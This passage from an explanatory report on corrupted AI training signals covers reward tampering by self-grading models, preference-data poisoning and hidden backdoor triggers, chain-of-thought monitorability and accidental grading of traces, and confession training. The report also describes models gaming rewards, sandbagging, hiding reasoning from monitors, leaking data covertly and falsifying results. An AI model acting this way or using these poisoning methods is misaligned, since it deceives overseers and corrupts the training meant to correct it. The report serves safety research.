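If honest work earns at most 0.8, for example, each honest step costs at least 0.2. The proof identifies the best policy but doesn't show that training will find it, so Africa and Ting trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The tasks were classifying film reviews, single-digit arithmetic and summarising news articles in one sentence. An external program scored each answer from 0 to 1, and the researchers compared three conditions:

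- The external score was the reward.
- The model also graded itself, but the external score was still the reward.
- The model's own grade was the reward.

When Llama's reward was its own grade, it soon gave its summaries about 0.95, while their external score stayed near 0.05. The external score was about 0.20 when it was used as the reward instead. Grade inflation, measured as the average self-grade minus the average external score, reached about 0.92 on summaries but only 0.20 on film reviews, where an answer is plainly right or wrong.

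Models also overrated their summaries when the grades had no effect on the reward, by about 0.55. Control over the reward therefore accounts for roughly 0.37 of the 0.92. The 0.55 may overstate their overconfidence, because the external program measured word overlap with a reference summary, and a good summary in different words can score poorly. The low external score of Llama's summaries is clearer evidence that the model had largely abandoned the task.

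Mistral kept working while it inflated its grades. It still answered 75% of the arithmetic questions correctly, so respectable accuracy doesn't rule out tampering.

Tampering was very easy in this experiment because the model only had to write a high number where the researchers had asked for one. The small model in Gupta and Joshi's survey that overwrote its evaluator had to take a separate action, but it had also been given the access it needed. Neither experiment tests whether a model would look for a way to reach a protected reward. Africa and Ting add that separating grades from rewards may not be enough for more capable models, which could inflate their grades to influence whether developers deploy them.

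### Chosen labels and random flips

People can corrupt a training signal by supplying false preference labels. When an attacker chooses which labels to falsify, those labels do far more damage than the same number of random errors.

Suppose a dataset contains 10,000 comparisons, 200 of them about one medicine, and raters preferred the more cautious response in 160 of the 200. Under the usual logistic formula, a reward model that learns this topic separately gives the cautious response an advantage of ln(160/40), or 1.39. The table shows the effect of 120 false labels, or 1.2% of the dataset.

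| Which labels are false | False labels about the medicine | Advantage of the cautious response |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.39 |
| 120 at random from the whole dataset | 2 or 3 | About 1.34 |
| 120 of the 160 cautious choices | 120 | −1.39 |

*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) gives a more general account. It studies direct preference optimization, which needs no reward model, for a simple class of policies. In that class, reversing one preference label shifts the training update by a fixed amount, whatever the model has learned so far. The difference between the two responses being compared determines the direction and size of the shift.

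An attacker looks for labels whose pushes on the model add up to the desired change. Together, 100 equally strong pushes in the same direction are 100 times as strong as one, but if they are all at right angles to one another, they are only 10 times as strong. Random label flips push in many directions, and their shared effect is mostly to weaken the preferences already in the data.

### Two poisoning experiments

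In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested whether an attacker could make a model praise or criticise a chosen company or group. They used two public preference datasets and six targets, including Coca-Cola, Pfizer and refugees. Another language model wrote responses that closely resembled those in the datasets but mentioned the target in the desired tone. The researchers then added comparisons favouring these responses.

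They then trained an 11-billion-parameter model in three rounds. In each round, the model wrote 32 responses to every prompt, a reward model picked the best one, and the model trained on the chosen responses. The attack succeeded in 18 of 24 combinations of dataset, target and tone. An attack counted as successful if mentions increased over the rounds and appeared in at least 10% of the top-ranked responses by the end. In 10 of the 12 combinations that called for praise, the model praised the target in response to at least 95% of prompts, even irrelevant ones. Criticism was harder to instil, and in five cases it appeared in at most 3% of responses.

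Repeated selection explains how a small share of false data can have such a large effect. Every attack succeeded when more than 5.3% of the model's responses contained the desired mention before the first round. At a rate of 5.3%, and assuming responses are independent, the chance that at least one of 32 responses to a prompt contains the mention is 1 − 0.947³², or about 82%. The reward model can then select a response with the mention for most prompts, and the next round starts from a model that produces more such responses.

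In 2023, Casper and colleagues described a hypothetical annotator who plants a hidden trigger, and Rando and Tramèr tested the idea in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*. They added a secret word to some prompts and reversed the labels so that the harmful response was marked as preferred. They wanted to produce a model that behaves safely unless a prompt contains the word. The table gives their results for models with 7 billion parameters. Accuracy is the share of test pairs in which the reward model scores the safer response higher.

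| Share of labels poisoned | Reward model accuracy without the trigger | Reward model accuracy with the trigger | Does the trigger work on the final model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73.1% | 73.3% | No |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% | No |
| 4% | 74.0% | 30.4% | No |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% | Yes |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% | Yes |

Poisoning 0.5% of the labels, or 212 conversations, cut the reward model's accuracy to 42.5% when the trigger was present. Transferring the effect to the final model took about ten times as many poisoned labels. Rando and Tramèr call RLHF "surprisingly robust" and conjecture that this is because it tolerates ordinary disagreement among raters.

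Their results give more support to the explanation that the attacker has less control over the policy's training than over the reward model's. Labels enter RLHF through the reward model, so tolerance of noisy labels should protect that model first, yet 212 false labels were enough to corrupt it. The resistance appeared in the next stage, when the policy writes its own responses. The attacker can supply prompts there but can't write or label the responses, so the policy has to produce something harmful before the reward model can reinforce it. Reward models with 4% and 5% poisoning were almost equally inaccurate, but the policy saw more prompts with the trigger at 5%. Running this stage twice made the attack work at 3%, but the effect was weaker than at 5% with a single run, so the number of such prompts can't be the whole explanation. An attack on a single topic also worked at 3%, but it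 spread little to other topics.

The two experiments' results are closer than they appear from the headline figures. Baumgärtner and colleagues say that poisoning 1–5% of the data is enough, but they also poisoned the examples that the model imitated before reinforcement learning. They poisoned 1% of the comparisons and 5.1% of the examples for one dataset, and 4.6% and 2.3% for the other, so about 5% of one of the two sets was poisoned in each case.

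Ordinary quality checks missed both attacks because the reward models did as well as before on clean comparisons. Searching for suspicious text is also difficult when the false responses closely resemble real ones, or when a safety dataset is supposed to contain harmful prompts. Baumgärtner and colleagues recommend taking the reward model's data and the imitation examples from different sources. When they used a clean reward model to rank a poisoned model's responses, the reward model picked few responses with the planted mention early on, but it picked them too once most responses contained the mention.

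### How many false labels an attacker needs

Two theoretical papers consider how many false labels an attacker needs. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who adds comparisons to an existing dataset to produce a particular policy. For RLHF, it proves that a number of added comparisons proportional to the size of the existing dataset is always enough. This is a very cautious upper bound. In the simplest setting, with a target reward vector of length 1, it is about seven times the size of the original dataset. The experiments needed far fewer, but they targeted a single behaviour rather than an entire policy.

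*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* cites this result as showing that attackers have to add many comparisons. But the proportional figure is an upper bound on the number needed, so fewer might be enough. Nika and colleagues prove a minimum for direct preference optimization, but it falls as the existing dataset grows and eventually reaches zero. They also find that the further the target policy is from the starting model, the better direct preference optimization resists attack relative to RLHF.

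For an attacker who can only reverse existing labels, Yang and colleagues prove a more useful minimum:

number of flips ≥ ‖*g*‖ / (2β)

Here ‖*g*‖ measures how strongly the honest data pull the model away from the attacker's target, and β is a training setting that scales the effect of each comparison. Each flip changes the update by at most 2β, so the attacker needs at least enough flips to cancel the pull. The pull adds up over all comparisons, so a larger honest dataset usually requires more flips.

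The same paper gives conditions under which no attack with a given number of flips can reach its target. A dataset is safer when individual comparisons have weak effects that point in different directions. A dataset that fails a condition may still be safe, but working out whether an attack exists is computationally hard in general.

Yang and colleagues also tested two methods of choosing which labels to flip. They first created a target by choosing seven flips among 50 real comparisons, so they knew a solution existed. Both methods found those seven flips. The test shows that an attacker can find a small set of effective flips when one exists, but not how often real datasets contain such a set.

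### What robust training guarantees

Methods designed for random noise assume that errors don't favour a particular outcome. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, instead limit the damage an attacker can do by flipping any set of up to *K* preference labels.

Their method scores each comparison by how much reversing its label would affect training, then removes the *K* comparisons with the highest scores. It doesn't try to identify which labels are false. Reversing a label doesn't change the comparison's score, so an attacker can't use flips to hide influential comparisons. A softer version keeps these comparisons but gives them less weight. For both versions, the researchers prove a limit on how far the trained policy can end up from one trained on clean data. The limit has two parts, one for the honest information the defence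 discards and one for the false labels that remain.

The guarantee holds only if *K* is at least the true number of flips, which a developer usually doesn't know. Setting *K* too high makes the defence discard more honest data than necessary. The method also depends on some comparisons mattering much more than others. If all of them mattered equally and 30% were false, removing 30% of the dataset could raise the false share to 43%, which would happen if the attacker had flipped only comparisons that the defence keeps.

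The researchers tested the defence on 160,000 comparisons with 30% of the labels reversed. They measured how far each policy diverged from one trained on clean data, with 0 meaning no difference. When the attack reversed the most influential comparisons, removing them cut the divergence from 0.155 to 0.018. The defence helped much less against reversals chosen to produce a specific policy. Adding it to a penalty for moving away from the starting model reduced the divergence from 0.130 to 0.118.

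Yang and colleagues describe 30% false labels as a severe stress test. They found that with fewer false labels, the defence could do more harm than the attack. The poisoning experiments above needed only about 5%, so a developer facing an attack of that size might be better off without the defence. The guarantees also cover only simple policies built on fixed text features, and the researchers' tests of other policies used small models.

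### Raters with a stake in the result

A rater can also misreport their preferences without planning an attack, perhaps because they want a chatbot to share their politics or recommend their employer's products. Baumgärtner and colleagues point out that marketing teams have a strong incentive to influence what models say. One of the datasets in their study takes its preferences from Reddit votes, so people could influence the data without working for a developer.

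The incentive to misreport depends partly on how developers combine the ratings. Suppose five raters honestly score a response 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8, for an average of 6. The rater who gave it an 8 can raise the average to 6.4, closer to their own view, by reporting 10 instead. If developers use the median, that change leaves the result at 6. This rater can change the median only by reporting a score below 6, which would move it further from 8. The median therefore removes the incentive to exaggerate, as long as each rater wants only for the result to be as close as possible to their own view.

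Raters can exaggerate their preferences in pairwise comparisons, even though they can only pick one response or the other, because the logistic formula infers the strength of a preference from how consistently people choose. Suppose 90% of raters mildly prefer response A and choose it 60% of the time, while the other 10% mildly prefer B and choose it 60% of the time. A then wins 58% of comparisons, and its learned advantage is 0.32. If the minority exaggerates by always choosing B, A's share falls to 54% and its learned advantage halves to 0.16.

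Checks for inconsistent answers would not catch these raters. Ghafouri and colleagues' approach of dropping the least consistent annotators would tend to keep these raters and remove honest people who found the choice difficult.

Raters have even more influence when they also write the prompts. In the dataset that Rando and Tramèr used, the same annotator wrote each prompt and judged the responses to it. They suggest giving the two jobs to different people, which would make it harder for a rater to concentrate false labels on one subject.

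## Oversight reports that are false, incomplete or unreadable

Even honest raters need to know what the model did. A coding agent can take thousands of steps on one task, so its supervisors often read a log, a summary or the chain of thought instead of checking the work itself. Sometimes even a complete record of the steps would not be enough. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety documentation for the company's flagship model, gives the example of sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. From the actions alone, a supervisor can't easily distinguish a sandbagging model from one that lacks the ability, and so has to rely on some report of why the model acted as it did.

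### Eliciting latent knowledge

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* how to train a model to report what it knows when people can't check the answer. Their example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of machinery too complicated for the owners to follow, so they watch the diamond through a camera. A network called the predictor forecasts the footage that would follow any sequence of actions, and the system chooses sequences whose predicted footage would look good to the owners. It may choose one in which a thief takes the diamond and leaves a picture of it in front of the lens, because the footage looks the same as if the diamond were still there.

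Like the user who reads a clean log after a hidden failure, the owners cannot tell from the footage that anything is wrong, but the predictor's internal state may reveal it. To forecast the footage, the predictor probably has to represent the thief and the picture somewhere in that state. This information, which the predictor uses but does not output, is its *latent knowledge*. The natural plan is to train another network, the *reporter*, to read the internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" People supply the answers when they are sure of them, and training rewards the reporter for matching those answers.

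Two different kinds of reporter would do well in this training. A *direct translator* converts what the predictor represents into an answer people can understand. A *human simulator* works out what a person watching the footage would believe and gives that as its answer.

| What happens | What a person believes | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | It is there | Yes | Yes |
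| A thief takes it in full view | It is gone | No | No |
| A thief takes it and leaves a picture | It is there | No | Yes |

The human simulator and the direct translator give different answers only when the theft is hidden, and people can't label those cases correctly because the theft fools them. If such cases get into the training data, they favour the wrong reporter, the human simulator. Suppose people label 1,000 examples, including 20 hidden thefts that they wrongly mark "yes". The human simulator matches all 1,000 labels and the direct translator only 980.

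One reply is to improve the labels by giving people more sensors, more time or AI assistants, so that they could recognise some of the hidden thefts and label them correctly. Christiano and colleagues accept that this helps, but training could then produce a simulator of the better-equipped person, who would still miss the most sophisticated tampering.

Another reply is to make the human simulator harder to learn. The simulator has to contain a model of human reasoning, so a penalty on complicated reporters might favour the translator. However, if the predictor represents the world very differently from people, translation could be more complicated than simulation. A penalty on computation might also favour the translator, which can reuse what the predictor has already computed, but guessing a person's answer may still take less computation than a full translation.

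*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) presented a method for answering yes-or-no questions from a language model's internal activity, without human labels. The method searches for a pattern in that activity that gives a statement and its negation opposite truth values. But a person's beliefs also have this consistency, so the pattern might represent what somebody thinks. *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) showed that when a character's opinion was added to the text, the method could recover that opinion instead of the correct answer.

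Christiano and colleagues look for a method that works in the worst case they can construct, but ordinary training may produce a translator without such a method. Researchers can test this by withholding from the labellers some facts that the researchers know, although success with those facts may not extend to facts that nobody knows. The approach also depends on the model representing the truth. One explanation for the failed probe is that Wen and colleagues' models never represented their persuasive answers as false. If so, even a perfect translator would have had no falsehood to report.

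### The chain of thought as a report

A chain of thought, or trace, differs from a log in that it can be part of the work it reports on. In an April 2026 risk update on its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic explains why this makes traces useful. A model can do only limited reasoning in one pass through its network, so for longer reasoning it has to write down intermediate steps and read them back. If a topic never appears legibly in the trace, the model probably isn't doing sophisticated step-by-step reasoning about it. Anthropic claims no more than this, and has little confidence that any leading model's trace is complete.

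*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines *monitorability* as whether a monitor, usually another language model, can use the information it has, such as a model's trace, to predict some property of that model's behaviour. The trace need not be complete. If a model leaves the step 2 × 2 = 4 out of a long multiplication, a monitor that knows this product can still follow the calculation.

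Traces can leave out things that matter. According to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, tools that read the model's internal activity showed that Mythos Preview suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts from behavioural testing without writing this in its trace. Omissions also make trends hard to interpret. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being evaluated in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. Apollo warned that the model might be less aware of tests or that its awareness might be "less visible to evaluators", Forkast reports. When a fluent trace omits the decisive consideration, a monitor has less reason to suspect a gap than when the trace is empty.

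A trace can also contain the relevant reasoning in a form nobody can follow. OpenAI's o3 model sometimes used ordinary words, such as "marinade", in ways that readers struggled to explain. One check is to replace the reasoning with a paraphrase, which should lower performance if the original wording carried a hidden meaning. Anthropic tried this with Mythos Preview on mathematics problems, and performance held up. Paraphrasing doesn't detect reasoning that the model never wrote down. Anthropic found that recent Claude models benefit slightly even from meaningless filler such as "1 2 3", which gives the network more passes to compute.

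A misleading trace gives a readable but false account. In one of OpenAI's health tests of GPT-6 Astra, researchers added a patient's opinion to a question. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the trace gave what looked like an independent reason for them. This is deceptive in the functional sense if training regularly produces such rationales because they earn approval, but the result alone doesn't show that training does this. The model may also have no access to the real cause of its answer.

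### Measuring what a monitor can detect

OpenAI's monitorability score combines the share of misbehaviour that a monitor catches with the share of good behaviour that it clears. In its simplest form, the score is the product of the two. A monitor that catches 80% of misbehaviour and clears 90% of good behaviour scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero.

Some of the tests change the prompt, for instance by adding a hint, and ask the monitor whether the change affected the answer. For each problem, Guan and colleagues estimate

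effect of the change = share of runs showing the behaviour with the change − share without it

With 30 runs of each kind, chance alone produces many apparent effects. An earlier version of the score kept every problem where the estimate was above zero. This included roughly half of the problems where the change had no effect, so the monitor lost marks on them for missing an influence that didn't exist.

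This misled the researchers about one training run. Late in training, the model had mostly stopped sandbagging on a sandbagging test, and its remaining wrong answers were largely ordinary mistakes. But monitorability appeared to fall, as if the model had learned to hide its sandbagging. Guan and colleagues now use 60% of the runs to decide whether a problem shows a clear effect and the other 40% to calculate the score. From about step 600 of training onward, fewer than 10% of the problems qualified under the new method, so the researchers no longer report a score for those steps.

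### Grading the trace

Developers who find an incriminating trace may be tempted to penalise it. OpenAI researchers studied the consequences in 2025. A language model monitoring a coding agent caught far more cheating when it read the agent's traces than when it saw only the agent's actions. The researchers then made the monitor's verdict part of the agent's reward. Light pressure of this kind reduced cheating, but under heavy pressure the agent kept cheating and stopped revealing its intentions in its traces. OpenAI and Anthropic both say they try to keep traces out of the reward, but both have accidentally let traces affect it.

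In the Mythos Preview risk update, Anthropic disclosed its largest known case, a technical error that gave the reward code in some training environments access to the model's chain of thought. The error affected about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes, all in three areas: using software through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering tasks. In some cases the reward code included preference models, whose scores could depend on the content of the chain of thought. The same error affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

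Anthropic doesn't know how much this changed Mythos Preview's reasoning, but thinks it plausibly affected the model's ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets. In the SHADE-Arena test, a model tries to complete a hidden side task while a monitor watches. Among transcripts with long traces, earlier models succeeded unnoticed in about 0% and Mythos Preview in about 3.8%. The comparison can't show whether the error was responsible, because Opus 4.6 was also trained with it and Mythos Preview is more capable overall. To isolate the error's effect, Anthropic would need a version of Mythos Preview trained without it.

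Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* ("CoT" stands for chain of thought) lists two other incidents. A separate error exposed traces in fewer than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's episodes, mostly near the end of training. Anthropic had also exposed the traces of an older model, Claude Opus 4, apparently because it had not decided whether avoiding this was a priority. Yet in a December 2025 note in the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, which was released between these two models, Anthropic (2025) said it had continued to refrain from training on the chain of thought.

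Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, argued that checking 100 random inputs to the reward process would probably have caught the larger error. If 8% of episodes contain the error, the chance that 100 independent samples include at least one such episode is 1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰, or more than 99.9%. For an error in 0.01% of episodes, the chance is only about 1%. Redwood also proposed a test that works at scale, which is to change only the trace and see whether the reward changes. It estimated that building a reliable check would have taken a couple of person-weeks.

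Readers disagreed about how much harm the error could have done. One commenter on Redwood's article argued that a grader of office work or computer use checks only whether the model finished the task, so the trace could not have affected the reward. Others replied that a preference model would give a lower score to a trace that stated an intention to cheat. Anthropic mentioned preference models, which supports the second view for some of the episodes, but it is unclear from this how many. Commenters also pointed out that the problem continued in Claude Opus 4.7, affecting 7.8% of episodes, and to a much smaller extent in Opus 4.8.

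Redwood Research acknowledged that Anthropic's risk report relies little on readable traces, so the errors may not reflect how careful the company is with its main safety measures. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood also doubted that the accidents were the main reason Claude models put less of their reasoning into traces than OpenAI's models do. He suspected that Claude doesn't clearly separate thinking from answering, so ordinary training on its answers also shapes its traces.

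### OpenAI's disclosure and its review

Redwood's article praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its traces out of the reward. In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed the same kind of fault in the training of several released models. Language model graders had been able to read the traces of the models they scored. OpenAI found this after building an automatic detection system and scanning its past training runs. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the training episodes. OpenAI concluded that the exposure was unlikely to have done substantial harm.

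OpenAI shared a draft with Redwood, revised it in response to criticism, and added information that Redwood had asked for. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees with OpenAI's conclusion. It describes these pieces of evidence:

- Graders that could see the trace gave much the same scores as graders that couldn't. The two kinds agreed about as often as two graders that both lacked the trace but had slightly different instructions.
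- Monitorability scores stayed fairly constant over the affected part of training. OpenAI also retrained GPT-5.4 Instant and found that its score did not change, but it didn't retrain GPT-5.4 Thinking.
- OpenAI deliberately trained models with graded traces. All but one of these experiments exposed more samples than any released model's training had, and the traits the researchers measured did not change substantially.

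Redwood judged that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about deploying the models. Its remaining concern is an effect too small or too specific for the tests to detect. Two graders with slightly different instructions might disagree 3% of the time, so the comparison can't exclude a 1% effect from seeing the trace. In a very large training run, 1% could still matter. Redwood guessed that GPT-5.4 Thinking's reinforcement learning might have covered ten trillion tokens. On that guess, the number of tokens whose reward depended on the trace could be as high as

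10¹³ × 1.5% × 1% = 1.5 billion

Redwood also described a more specific possibility, in which the model mentions a harmful goal in 0.1% of the affected traces and the grader lowers the reward only in those. The model might learn to stop mentioning the goal while the rest of its reasoning stayed the same, and the monitorability score would not move. Redwood puts such cases at 1.5 in every 10,000 episodes, but 0.1% of 1.5% is 1.5 in 100,000, so the pressure would be ten times weaker than the review suggests. The scenario is still possible, because traits may differ in how quickly training changes them, and OpenAI's experiments measured other traits, such as how confident the trace sounds.

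Redwood tentatively gave a 3% chance that the grading had suppressed mentions of harmful goals or other worrying things. Even if it had, Redwood expected the trace to reveal most attempts at a harmful task, since the model would still need to reason about the task. The developers would mainly have lost early evidence that something was wrong with the model. Redwood added that its assessment depends on trusting OpenAI, and that the published evidence would not convince a reader who suspected selective reporting.

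Traces can also deteriorate without any such accident. Redwood points out that training on final answers can change the reasoning too, and that developers train new models partly on the output of old ones. If a model has learned to omit something, later models may therefore learn to omit it too. Anthropic describes a similar inheritance in Mythos Preview, whose training starts with transcripts from earlier Claude models.

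### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's September 2026 report on GPT-6 Astra shows a substantial loss of monitorability that grading accidents apparently don't explain. OpenAI is "fairly confident" that no significant direct pressure on the traces was involved. The report compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, using three kinds of monitor.

| What the monitor sees | How well it detects Astra's behaviour, compared with Sol's |
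|---|---|
| The trace, without actions | Worse at most trace lengths, with a smaller gap for long traces |
| Actions and outputs, without the trace | Better |
| Both | Worse at most lengths |

Most of the loss comes from omission. Astra's traces are shorter than Sol's, and more of them are empty or nearly empty. In a few tests, they are also less informative than Sol's at the same length. On impossible coding tasks, for example, Astra tended to describe a forbidden workaround as ordinary code organisation, while Sol more openly called it a way around the rule. The better results from actions alone are partly misleading. In one test, both models covertly leaked confidential figures, and Astra scored better because it hid them less well.

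Astra also has far more control over what its reasoning traces contain than Sol or GPT-5.5 Thinking. OpenAI told the models to follow arbitrary rules while reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. In traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the rules 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. When Astra was asked a history question and told to think about anything else, it gave the correct answer after a trace about sunlight on a wooden desk, which had no connection with how it found that answer.

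The desk example involves a question that needs little reasoning. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide long reasoning in unrelated text, so a task that needs long reasoning should still leave evidence. But Astra can do more tasks with no written reasoning. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggest that the length of task it can do this way, measured by how long the task takes a person, may have grown about tenfold. Astra's control over its traces rose along with this ability during training, and OpenAI is still investigating the cause.

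OpenAI emphasises that its findings come largely from tests in which it told Astra to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol. But the shorter and less informative traces appeared without any such instruction, and the lower rate of violations is harder to verify when traces contain less information. OpenAI released the model on the grounds that its good behaviour is the main protection and monitoring an additional one. It says it will not accept further losses beyond an unspecified limit without new evidence that models behave well outside training. But Tomek Korbak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, wrote that monitoring of traces has "no good substitute now", as The Stack reported.

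### Training models to confess

OpenAI lists confessions among the methods that might supplement traces. *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (Joglekar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests them. After a model answers, the researchers ask it for a separate account of whether it followed its instructions. A judge rewards this account only for honesty, and the score doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so a model that cheated isn't penalized for admitting it. The researchers trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on invented facts, broken instructions, scheming and reward hacking. The model often confessed to failings that its main answer concealed, and training made its confessions modestly more honest.

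*Spilling the Beans* (2025) reports that this kind of honesty can carry over to other situations. The researchers trained models to admit simple factual mistakes when asked, and the models became more likely to reveal hidden objectives in unrelated tasks, even under pressure to conceal them. Those objectives came from instructions, so the result may not apply to goals that a model acquires in training.

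Anthropic used a related method on Mythos Preview. After the model overstepped its permissions in early internal use, Anthropic added training environments that penalise such behaviour. Some start from a transcript into which Anthropic has already written the misbehaviour, so that the model learns to admit what went wrong and avoid making it worse. They do not reward finishing the task, because such a reward could favour a better-hidden version of the same behaviour.

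A confession can't reveal a mistake that the model hasn't noticed. The judge can also be wrong, which brings back the problem of the human simulator. Suppose a model cheats on 100 tasks and the judge can detect 70 cases. The model may score higher by confessing only to those 70 than by confessing to all 100, because the judge would accept its denials in the other 30 cases and could mark confessions to them as false. The training is safest on tasks where the developers planted the violation or hold the evidence, but they most need honest confessions on all the other tasks.

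Astra did not reliably admit to falsifying data in a test by Apollo Research, described in OpenAI's report. In a simulated research task on AI welfare, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When Apollo asked follow-up questions, Astra sometimes repeated its false claims to a human or withheld a correction. Apollo doesn't treat the low falsification rate as substantial evidence about the model's alignment, partly because mentions of being evaluated appeared in Astra's traces in up to half of the samples.

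## How existing frameworks classify these failures

None of the frameworks below for classifying AI training failures separates deceptive signals from degraded ones. Some classify failures by where in the process they occurred, and others by who intended harm, how a measure diverged from its goal, or whether anyone could notice. A model hiding its errors and a tired rater making mistakes can therefore fall into the same class under one framework but not under another.

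### The stage at which something went wrong

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, studied accidents, in which designers have a task in mind but the system they build does something harmful and unexpected. They sort accidents by where in the design process the fault lies:

- The designers specified the wrong objective, so even a system that learned perfectly would do harm.
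- The designers know the right objective, or could recognise good behaviour, but checking it is too expensive to do often.
- The objective is right, but the system learns from too little data or badly chosen data, or does damage while it experiments.

Amodei and colleagues use the running example of a robot that cleans an office. If its reward depends on seeing no mess, it might cover the mess or disable its own vision. They call this reward hacking and classify it as a problem of wrong objectives. Their category also includes systematic errors that involve no deception. For example, if an advertising program shows popular adverts in larger type, a brief burst of clicks can make an advert permanently dominant, because larger type attracts more clicks. The clicks are real but no longer measure which adverts are useful.

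Degraded signals mostly fall under the problem of objectives that are hard to check. The best reward for a cleaning robot might be the opinion of a user who had inspected the office for hours, but training has to rely on quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible. In the version that Amodei and colleagues formalise, the agent sees its reward in only a few episodes, although its performance in all of them counts. The missing rewards are flagged as missing, as they are in monitored Markov decision processes. A shortage of good feedback can also make deception possible. Amodei and colleagues note that relying on quicker checks makes reward hacking worse, because a thorough inspection might have found the mess that the robot hid under the rug.

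*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) treats security as a separate subject, so a poisoned dataset has no obvious place in its scheme. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compares three of the original paper's problems with real cases to find what such frameworks don't adequately address.

Casper and colleagues also sort problems by location, but only within RLHF, according to whether they arise in collecting human feedback, training the reward model or training the policy. They also separate *tractable* problems, which better RLHF could address, from *fundamental* ones, which need some other method. Nearly all the faults in this report that involve raters fall under human feedback, so the tractable–fundamental division is more informative here.

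The division between tractable and fundamental problems doesn't match the one between degradation and deception. Casper and colleagues classify both careless mistakes and deliberate poisoning by an annotator as tractable. Their fundamental problems include both the risk that a model will mislead its evaluators and people's inability to judge difficult work, which requires no deception. They cite Saunders and colleagues (2022), who found that people checking a model's summaries missed more than half of the critical errors even without a time limit.

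One of their examples shows how lost information can make the worse option win. Option A is always worth 1, and raters always see that. Option B is worth 10, but 60% of the time raters overlook its merits and think it is worth nothing. In pairwise comparisons, A wins 60% of the time. If the same raters gave numerical scores instead, B would average 4 and A would average 1. Nobody has misled the raters, and they overlook B's merits equally often in both cases, but comparisons don't record how much better B looks when raters notice its merits.

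Some failures can fit more than one category. Casper and colleagues classify evaluators' limited view of events as a tractable problem and their susceptibility to being misled as a fundamental one, though they acknowledge that the boundary between the two classes is soft. The software assistant that sends its error messages where the user won't read them fits both, because it misleads the user by exploiting their limited view.

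### The objectives that differ

Casper and colleagues point out that a policy can fail after training even if every reward was correct. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives a framework for one version of this problem. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally for options that score well on an objective represented inside it. A training algorithm fits this definition because it searches for settings of a neural network that earn high reward. The trained network might also fit it, for example by comparing possible plans before acting.

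There are three objectives: what the designers intended, what the training process rewards, and what the trained network pursues. *Outer alignment* means matching the training objective to the designers' intention, and *inner alignment* means matching the network's own objective to the training objective.

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the inner gap with an agent rewarded for reaching doors in a maze. All the doors in training happen to be red, so the rewards, though accurate, are the same for "reach a door" and "reach something red". If the doors are later blue and other objects are red, an agent that learned the second objective will skilfully navigate to those objects instead of the doors.

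Most corrupted signals create an outer gap, whatever their cause. A biased rater, a broken sensor and a poisoner can all make training reward something the designers did not intend, so this framework groups them together, much as Everitt and colleagues do in their single class of corrupt reward. Random errors create an outer gap only if they change which behaviour earns the most reward.

The classification of missing rewards depends on how developers handle them. Recording each missing reward as zero changes the training objective and creates an outer gap. Leaving those episodes out avoids the false zeros, but the remaining rewards may fit several objectives, as they did in the maze.

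Deception can involve either an outer or an inner gap. If raters prefer runs with hidden errors, a model that hides errors is doing what its training objective rewards, so the gap is outer. Hubinger and colleagues are more concerned about *deceptive alignment*, in which a model understands the training objective and pursues it only as a means to some other goal. This gap is inner, and the model may deserve every reward because it does good work during training. In that case, the reward signal has not failed under this report's working definitions, but a developer who treats the high rewards as evidence of the model's goals will still reach a false conclusion.

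The framework is hard to apply from behaviour alone, because whether a network is an optimizer depends on its internal structure. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because a designer optimized it for that, not because the cap optimizes anything itself. Likewise, a model may reliably hide errors because training selected that habit, without any internal search for ways to deceive.

### How a measure comes apart from its goal

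Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to stop working once people use it as a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, sort such failures by mechanism:

- **Regressional:** The measure equals the goal plus noise, so choosing the highest scores also selects favourable noise.
- **Extremal:** Selection moves the system into a range where the old relationship no longer holds. A wind gauge, for example, may read too low above its design limit.
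- **Causal:** The person using the measure intervenes in a way that breaks its connection to the goal. A teacher who alters grades doesn't improve learning.
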